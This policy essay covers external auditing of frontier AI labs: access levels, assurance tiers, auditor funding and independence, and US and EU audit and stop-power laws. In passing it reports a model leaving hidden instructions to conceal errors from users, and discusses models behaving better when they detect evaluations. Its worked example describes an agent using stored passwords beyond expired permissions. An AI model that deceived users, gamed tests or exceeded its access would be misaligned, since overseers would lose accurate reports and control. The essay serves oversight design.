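An outsider with black-box access, which means being able to send a model requests and read its outputs, can test a company's claim that the model refuses to help people break into computer networks. One harmful answer disproves the claim, but a long run of refusals is weaker evidence that it is true. A model that complied with 0.3 per cent of such requests would still refuse 1,000 in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). Given a million such requests, it would comply about 3,000 times. A major advantage of black-box testing is that anyone with an account can do it, so the company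 can't choose the tester.

Suppose the company claims that its training did not reward the model for deceiving people. The auditor can't check this from outputs alone, because they can reveal deception but not where it came from. The auditor also needs the training data, the logs of how training scored the model's attempts, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. By questioning successive checkpoints, the auditor can find out roughly when the deception began and then look at what training was rewarding at the time. In one case reported by UA.News, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training for later versions of itself to hide errors from users.

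A company might also claim that it stops using a model internally when the model's agents evade their restrictions. Testing the model cannot verify this claim because it concerns what managers do. The auditor needs records of how staff used the model, monitoring alerts, notes of managers' decisions, and interviews with the people involved.

Auditors often go wrong by testing one part of a company and drawing conclusions about the whole, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might approve a company's main product while staff use an unreleased model with fewer safeguards. The break-in at Hugging Face was a case of this. An auditor might also approve a secure public product when the servers that store the model are not secure, so a thief could copy the model and run it without safeguards.

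### How the argument about access moved on

In January 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was insufficient for rigorous audits. They wanted auditors to have white-box access, which would let them see all of a model's internal calculations and weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They also wanted auditors to have documents and data from the model's development.

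Practice changed slowly. Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025, most evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users, and early access rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. Companies sometimes changed a model halfway through an evaluation, which made the earlier results useless.

By September 2026, the debate was more about when auditors should start work than how much of a model they could inspect. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument fits what happened at OpenAI.

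### Why behaviour in tests may not predict behaviour in use

A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better during the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of test tasks and behaves perfectly in those. In a test of 500 tasks, the evaluator would expect to see one case of misbehaviour instead of ten, and would see none about 37 per cent of the time (0.998⁵⁰⁰). A longer test wouldn't solve the problem, because the measured rate would settle near 0.2 per cent instead of 2.

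Companies can also shape a product to suit a test. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares this with Volkswagen, whose cars reduced emissions when their software detected an official test. The paper also points out that users change their behaviour in response to a system and find uses that nobody planned. In 2016, for example, users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay quickly got it to post abuse.

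A company can also change the product after the test, for example by connecting the model to a new tool, loosening a filter or rewriting its standing instructions.

Deeper access helps with some of these problems. An auditor who can read logs of real use doesn't have to rely on staged tasks, and one who can inspect the model's internal workings may be able to tell when it has recognised a test. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, and want companies to promise not to train on the auditors' questions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work on the related question of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

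Logs of real use do not settle every dispute. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending for both groups. The two sides used different definitions of fairness, so more data would not have resolved the disagreement.

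### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues published their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels describe how much assurance an audit provides, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Scope | What the audit can detect | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
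| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outputs from several versions of a model; a few internal documents and interviews | One AI system | Glaring faults | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's workings; samples of logs and training data; decision records; staff from several departments | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026 |
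| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any relevant record or employee | The whole company | Most concealment | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The whole company, including its computing hardware | Deliberate, well-funded deception | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depend on significant investment beginning soon. AAL-4 is for cases such as a US-China treaty, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

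The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. An AAL-2 auditor gathers evidence directly and reruns some of the company's own tests, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The Ombudsman who first investigated Robodebt made a similar assumption, and officials misled him.

For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It suggests these could include any company that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. It estimates that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year, though these figures are very uncertain. The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would get some of this work.

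The newest arrangements don't fit the scale exactly. Apollo's four months at OpenAI resemble AAL-2 in length and the kinds of evidence available, but cover only four claims. METR's access at Anthropic is broader. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026). Anthropic staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Those exceptions seem to rule out AAL-3, which requires full access to every model.

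### The companies' case for limits

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and should prove they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. It says companies should protect their training data and model weights. It also warns that a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone get around them, and that rerunning a company's tests takes a lot of time and computing power.

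Security is a strong reason to limit auditors' access to model weights, since anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies. An auditor with several clients could also leak one company's methods to another. But these reasons apply less to notes from a safety meeting, which might only embarrass the company if they leaked.

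The fee is a weak reason to refuse an audit. A $1 million audit would cost about 0.005 per cent of $19 billion, the lowest annual capital spending that Koivula and Tlaie give for a top AI company. Lost staff time and delayed releases are more serious concerns, especially for a company that thinks its rivals won't wait.

Secure on-site work removes much of the security risk, because auditors can read documents without taking copies away. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) includes protocols for an on-site environment and for resolving disputes. Companies already share secrets in a similar way before a merger, when a "clean team" reads the other side's confidential files but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. But a company can monitor what an auditor does on a company laptop, so the agreement needs to forbid this. Anthropic and Britain's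 AI Security Institute have tried software that hides the model from the tester and the test from the company, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Under staged access, a company gives more access to evaluators it has reason to trust. Anthropic has three tiers. SecureBio, in the lowest, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. These tiers are sensible if trust depends on security and skill, but they would give evaluators a reason to be lenient if promotion also depended on favorable findings.

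Controlled redaction means agreeing in advance what a company may remove from a report. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can remove information in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues would go further and give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, they want the auditor to assume the evidence would count against the company, as financial auditors do.

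### Who pays the auditor

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, but how to pay them is a harder problem.

| Source of money | Example | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The audited company | Anthropic pays Accenture; OpenAI pays Apollo and Goodfire | The auditor wants the next contract |
| A levy on all the companies | Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund | Nobody has tried it in frontier AI, and companies could stop contributing |
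| Government | Britain's AI Security Institute | Political influence; pay below industry levels |
| Philanthropy | Non-profits that bring their own funding | Unpredictable and probably too small |

Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. An evaluator that worked only for frontier AI companies, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to stay under 15 per cent, but only six companies signed the White House document. Brundage and colleagues therefore think AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other kinds of business.

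But a large firm with many clients isn't necessarily independent either. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The total was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue but mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who handled the account. Accenture, which has other business with Anthropic, is in a similar position. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026) mentions an open letter in which a group of evaluators opposed such ties.

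Koivula and Tlaie want each company to pay 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million a year, into a common fund. At the prices above, $10 million would buy up to ten AAL-2 audits. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would both choose and pay the assessors. Choosing them is essential because the Gujarat experiment combined central payment with random assignment and repeat checks. However, the initial money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association.

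Public money already supports the largest evaluator, Britain's AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. They estimate that METR has about 21 to 50 staff, that Apollo has 15 to 20, and that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. These figures date from January 2026, and the non-profits may have grown since. The six people Apollo is sending to OpenAI would be 30 to 40 per cent of the staff it had then. Sending six people to each of the six companies that signed the White House document would take 36 people.

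No payment model removes an auditor's dependence on the company for access. METR takes no fee from OpenAI, but it can't work there if OpenAI stops inviting it. Auditors paid from a common fund would have the same problem unless the fund's members had to admit them. Brundage and colleagues didn't recommend a particular model, but they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company.

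### Accreditation and cooling-off periods

Any organisation can currently call itself an AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with extra certificates in fields such as biosecurity. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their credentials. They model this body on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

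Accreditation can exclude incompetent auditors, but it does little to change auditors' incentives, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. Inspection is more promising if inspectors repeat some audits using the same evidence and compare their conclusions with the auditors'.

Cooling-off periods require people to wait before moving between an AI company and its auditor. They reduce the temptation to go easy on a future employer or old colleagues. But the people who best understand frontier models have often just left an AI company, and may still hold shares they can't easily sell. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work on an audit, while the lead auditor holds no direct stake in the company. This seems a reasonable compromise as long as the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it.

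### Protection for researchers and employees

An uninvited researcher who breaks a company's terms of service to test a model's safeguards could lose their account and be sued. Invited auditors also risk lawsuits. A company whose share price fell after a critical report could sue a non-profit auditor with 20 staff. Brundage and colleagues want legal "safe harbours" that would protect researchers from lawsuits and from losing their accounts if they test in good faith, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse what they find. Companies could promise much of this in their own terms without waiting for legislation. Brundage and colleagues also warn against protecting auditors so completely that neither the auditor nor the developer is liable when a model does harm.

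Employees have more to lose than outside auditors. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals.

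A clear rule about what a company's staff may tell auditors would help. Anthropic's staff may discuss any subject with METR except those they know are off limits. That rule is easier to follow than OpenAI's list of approved subjects for conversations with Apollo, but it is still only a promise by Anthropic.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, forbids developers to punish certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. The law does not extend this protection to reports made to outside evaluators. A worried researcher may therefore be safer reporting to the attorney general than answering an embedded assessor's question, even though the assessor could check the claim much sooner. Legislators could protect reports to accredited auditors too. Koivula and Tlaie also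 want a protected channel through which assessors can report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate.

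## Authority and follow-up in AI audit laws and proposals

Even an auditor with full access and independent funding can write a report that nobody has to answer. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to address this, mostly by requiring companies to publish more and, in Illinois, to hire an auditor. None of the laws below lets an auditor stop a deployment. The European Commission can restrict a model, and a bill in the US Congress would give the Secretary of Commerce a similar power.

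### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, reduce their serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

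Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, ask for access to a model's source code, and test the model or appoint independent experts to test it. It can then ask the developer to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This is formally a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

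An expert appointed by the Commission is in a stronger position than an evaluator invited by OpenAI, because the expert can rely on the Commission's power to demand access and reports to a body that can restrict the model. But the expert can't force the Commission to act.

The Act does not itself require developers to hire outside evaluators. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified outsiders test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a lot while the field has only a few hundred full-time assessors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

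### Illinois, California and New York

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework (their own rules for managing catastrophic risks) and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois have since copied much of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. They apply to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The law also sets rules for what the auditor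 may see and what the developer must publish (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The audit checks whether developers comply with frameworks they write themselves, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and a moderately thorough audit could cost that much.

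In September 2026, California regulated AI auditors without requiring audits. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or expert AI auditors. Developers do not have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the office of Sen. McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. Developers may still want an audit, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat the audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This gives careful companies some reward for being audited, but it also gives careless companies a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

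AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits that companies need to comply with California law. An auditor may not examine its own work, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the audited company in the past 12 months. The audit report must list faults, suggest remedies where appropriate, and describe any gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor gives this report to the audited company, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) does not require anyone to publish it. The state can remove a bad auditor from the register, but the law gives the state no power over the model.

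New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, who must report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it does not require audits. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act dropped that ban, which was the closest any of the three states came to creating a power to stop a release.

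### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Its six signatories pledged to work with an outside auditor, but no court can enforce the pledge directly. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, though this would be a slow and uncertain way to get an audit done.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July 2026. Under the bill, a developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework. One that had spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether the framework was good enough, which a compliance audit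 may never consider.

The assessor could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, it would send a report to the department and the developer at the same time, so that the developer couldn't negotiate the findings first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it had done or would do about each recommendation, and the assessor would have seven days to judge whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the department the assessor's opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

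A developer that missed these deadlines could owe up to $1 million a day. But no clause plainly requires it to carry out a recommendation, so it could reply on time with a poor plan and forward an adverse opinion.

The bill gives auditors an unusual reason to be strict. The department must revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor verified turns out to be unacceptably risky, unless the assessor had reported the fault and recommended an adequate fix. Gujarat's auditors had the opposite incentive, because reporting faults lost them business. Assessors under the bill might respond by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the important ones harder to find. The developer would still choose its assessor, and the assessor would be immune from most lawsuits.

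Under the bill, only the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, and only for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, such as through a cyberattack or a developer losing control of a model. An assessor who found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then immediately issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, sale or internal use.

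That provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the result. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day. A company earning $100 million a day from a model could afford that, so the bill's prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations are probably the stronger deterrent.

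The bill's prospects are uncertain. As introduced, it would override state laws on AI audits, probably including the Illinois law before the first audit under it. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive, but the new text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is unclear what the party will do on AI.

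A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The Hugging Face break-in prompted the bill, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the incident. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began during a test and mostly involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not cover it.

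| Measure and status | Who can demand evidence | Who must publish | Who must reply | Who can order a stop | Who checks afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | Commission | Developers that signed the Code, in summary where needed | Developer, to the Commission | Commission | Commission |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Auditor | Developer | None reported | None reported; Attorney General can seek penalties | Next year's auditor |
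| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Nobody, from a developer | State agency, its criteria only | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 (register due by 2029) | State agency, from auditors only | State agency, auditors' details only | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act (in effect from January 2027) | State, through compulsory incident reports | Developer, its framework | No audit to reply to | Nobody; Attorney General can seek penalties | No compulsory audit |
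| White House Accord (signed September 2026) | Nobody, by law | Nobody, by law | Nobody, by law | Nobody | Nobody, by law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill in committee, under revision) | Licensed assessor and Commerce Department | Developer | Developer, within 14 days | Secretary of Commerce | Assessor; the department can order extra checks |

The enacted American laws are weakest on follow-up (last column). In Illinois, follow-up comes at the next yearly audit, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

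### Borrowing from other fields

A simple rule from US transport safety would work well for AI. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The reply, which is public, must give a timetable for whatever the department will adopt and reasons for whatever it refuses. This duty does not guarantee action, and automatic train controls still took decades, but it makes it harder for the department to ignore a recommendation unnoticed.

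The FRONTIER Act would put a duty like this on the developer but not the government. If an assessor warned the Secretary of Commerce of an imminent catastrophe, the Secretary would not have to reply. The department's reports to Congress would have to list the orders it issued, but not the warnings it declined to act on. State attorneys general who had opted in would receive the warnings, which offers some protection. A better rule would require the Secretary, within a few days, to issue an order or send Congress written reasons for not doing so.

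The base-closure rule addresses a different problem, that operators accept the easy recommendations and leave the hard ones. The president and Congress had to accept or reject the commission's whole list, though the president could send it back once for changes. Unless Congress rejected the list within 45 days, which it never did, the Pentagon had to start the closures within two years and finish within six.

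For AI, an investigating panel could propose a package of conditions after a serious incident, such as a new monitoring system, limits on internal use and a retest. The package would take effect unless the regulator rejected it as a whole, with reasons, within 30 days. A developer could not adopt the monitoring and ignore the limits, whereas NASA flew *Discovery* with three of 15 conditions unmet. The regulator could reject several good conditions because of one bad one, so the panel would need a chance to revise its package. The all-or-nothing rule worked for military base closures partly because most legislators wanted to save money and few had a base on the list. An AI package aimed at a single powerful company would not divide its opponents in the same way.

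Australia has used independent monitors to follow up on inquiries. The state of Victoria held a royal commission into the bushfires of February 2009, which killed 173 people. It then appointed Neil Comrie, a former state police chief, to monitor how the government carried out the commission's 67 recommendations. He reported publicly on progress and checked unfinished work in later years, but he could not order anyone to finish it.

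An AI monitor would need technical staff, the auditor's evidence and the right to repeat tests. It would also need to check more than whether recommendations were carried out, since Robodebt's managers made good progress on the recommendations they received while the debts stayed unlawful. A monitor for a faulty AI agent should check whether the company installed the promised filter and measure how often the agent still misbehaves.

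In Britain, campaigners want an independent national body to track the recommendations of inquiries, but the 2024 House of Lords committee preferred a new parliamentary committee. A committee can question a minister or chief executive in public and ask again the next year, which a monitor's written report cannot do. But a committee has little technical expertise, and its members change after elections. The two would work better together, with the monitor testing the system and the committee demanding an explanation if the system failed. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress every year on the market for AI assessors. Having it also check a sample of the promised repairs would be a modest addition.

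### One fault from finding to closure

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that manages customers' servers. An auditor gives the agent 1,000 tasks in which its permission to use a server expires halfway through. In 20 of them (2 per cent), the agent finds a stored password and keeps using the server. Customers run about 50,000 such tasks a day, so the agent may be exceeding its permissions 1,000 times a day.

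The timetable below combines the FRONTIER Act's deadlines with the mechanisms from other fields. No existing law provides all of it, and its numbers are invented.

| Day | Step | If nobody acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The auditor sends the finding to the company and the regulator together | The auditor risks its licence |
| 3 | The regulator restricts the agent or gives written reasons for declining | The auditor's proposed restriction takes effect for 45 days |
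| 13 | Last day for the company to appeal | The restriction stands |
| 17 | The company replies with a correction plan | Daily fines begin |
| 24 | The auditor judges the plan | The regulator appoints another auditor |
| 43 | An appeal panel decides; a second evaluator reports the retest | The restriction lapses on day 48 unless the regulator makes a longer order |
| 138 | The regulator closes the case | The case stays on a public list of open faults |

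On day 3 the regulator orders the company to block the agent from accessing stored passwords. Customers can still use the agent for tasks that don't need them, and the company's chatbot is unaffected. If the regulator had done nothing, the auditor's proposed restriction would have taken effect anyway. This default gives the auditor's finding some force, but the regulator can still overrule the auditor by giving reasons.

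The company accepts the finding but says the restriction is too broad. It plans to have software outside the model check every permission, and to retrain the model not to look for passwords. The auditor approves of the software check but thinks the retraining might only teach the model to recognise the test. Meanwhile, the appeal panel lets customers who have deleted their stored passwords use the full agent again.

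A second evaluator then runs the retest with new tasks, on the version customers use. To lift the restriction, the regulator requires evidence that the agent breaks its permissions in fewer than one task in 1,000. An agent that failed at exactly that rate would have about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure, but only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000. The evaluator therefore runs 3,000 tasks and finds no failures, and the regulator lifts the restriction on day 48.

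The case stays open for another 90 days while the evaluator reads logs of real use, because customers may give the agent tasks unlike those in the test. It closes on day 138. On day 200 the company releases a new version, and a routine check finds 5 failures in 500 tasks. If the true rate were still one in 1,000, the chance of five or more failures would be less than one in 5,000. The regulator reopens the case and restores the restriction, and the company has to explain why its repair did not last.

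Existing laws would handle this fault much less directly. In Illinois, the auditor could report it as a violation if the company's framework had promised to prevent it, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty. In California, the company could keep a voluntary audit private. The European Commission could demand evidence and ask for a restriction if the fault involved a breach of the Act or a systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor could recommend a fix, but the Secretary could not suspend the agent on these facts, because the bill reserves that remedy for imminent catastrophes and a thousand small intrusions a day need not threaten 50 lives or $1 billion of property. The bill offers little remedy for serious faults below that threshold, which are likely to be more common.

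### Objections to a power to stop

People who oppose a power to stop AI models worry that the industry or a politician will capture it. This worry is reasonable, given that the president recently removed the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The FRONTIER Act gives the final decision to a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss, and lets that person overrule the department's own AI security official. A president could therefore use the power to spare a friendly company or target a hostile one.

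The bill guards fairly well against a malicious order. The Secretary must give reasons, tell Congress within three days and publish final orders, and a court can overturn an arbitrary final order. The bill guards less well against a corrupt failure to act, because there is no order to appeal. It would help to require the Secretary to answer the assessor's warning, and to let a state attorney general ask a court to enforce that duty.

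A regulator can also stop a safe model by mistake. Suppose suspending an agent for 45 days costs the company and its customers $45 million, and leaving a real fault in place would do $150 million of harm on average. A suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 30 per cent (45 / 150). Blocking only the dangerous feature, at a cost of $9 million, is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 6 per cent. A regulator can therefore justify a narrow restriction on weaker evidence, and the FRONTIER Act allows restrictions limited to particular users, purposes or features.

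This reply is weaker for a small developer with one product, which might not survive 45 days without sales. Under the bill, a company generally could not challenge a provisional order in court until there was a final order, and the hearing officer would work for the Secretary who had issued the provisional one. An independent appeal panel, as in the worked example, would be fairer. Compensating companies for clearly mistaken orders would also be fair, though it might make regulators too cautious.

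Developers and their critics both worry about delay. Developers fear that regulators will hold up useful products, including updates that fix safety faults. None of the measures in the table requires a regulator's approval before each release, so a stop would normally follow a specific finding, and a sensible stop order would exempt repairs. Critics fear that regulators will act too slowly to prevent harm. The European Commission, for example, took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. Short deadlines with automatic consequences address both concerns better than a general instruction to act promptly, but the regulator needs enough skilled staff to meet them.

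Finally, companies might move. The EU's rules apply to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a company that wanted European customers could not escape them by moving its headquarters. It could instead withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept some of its newest models out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. People elsewhere had no more protection than before. The US market is larger and harder to give up, and the FRONTIER Act would also cover models that a developer used only internally, which would limit the benefit of training them abroad.

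Keeping a model within a regulator's reach is harder when its developer publishes the weights. A stop order can make the developer take down its own copy, but it can't remove the thousands of copies that people have already downloaded, some of them in countries that would ignore the order. An auditor therefore has to find the fault before release, and a power to stop is useful only if the regulator is ready to use it before then.
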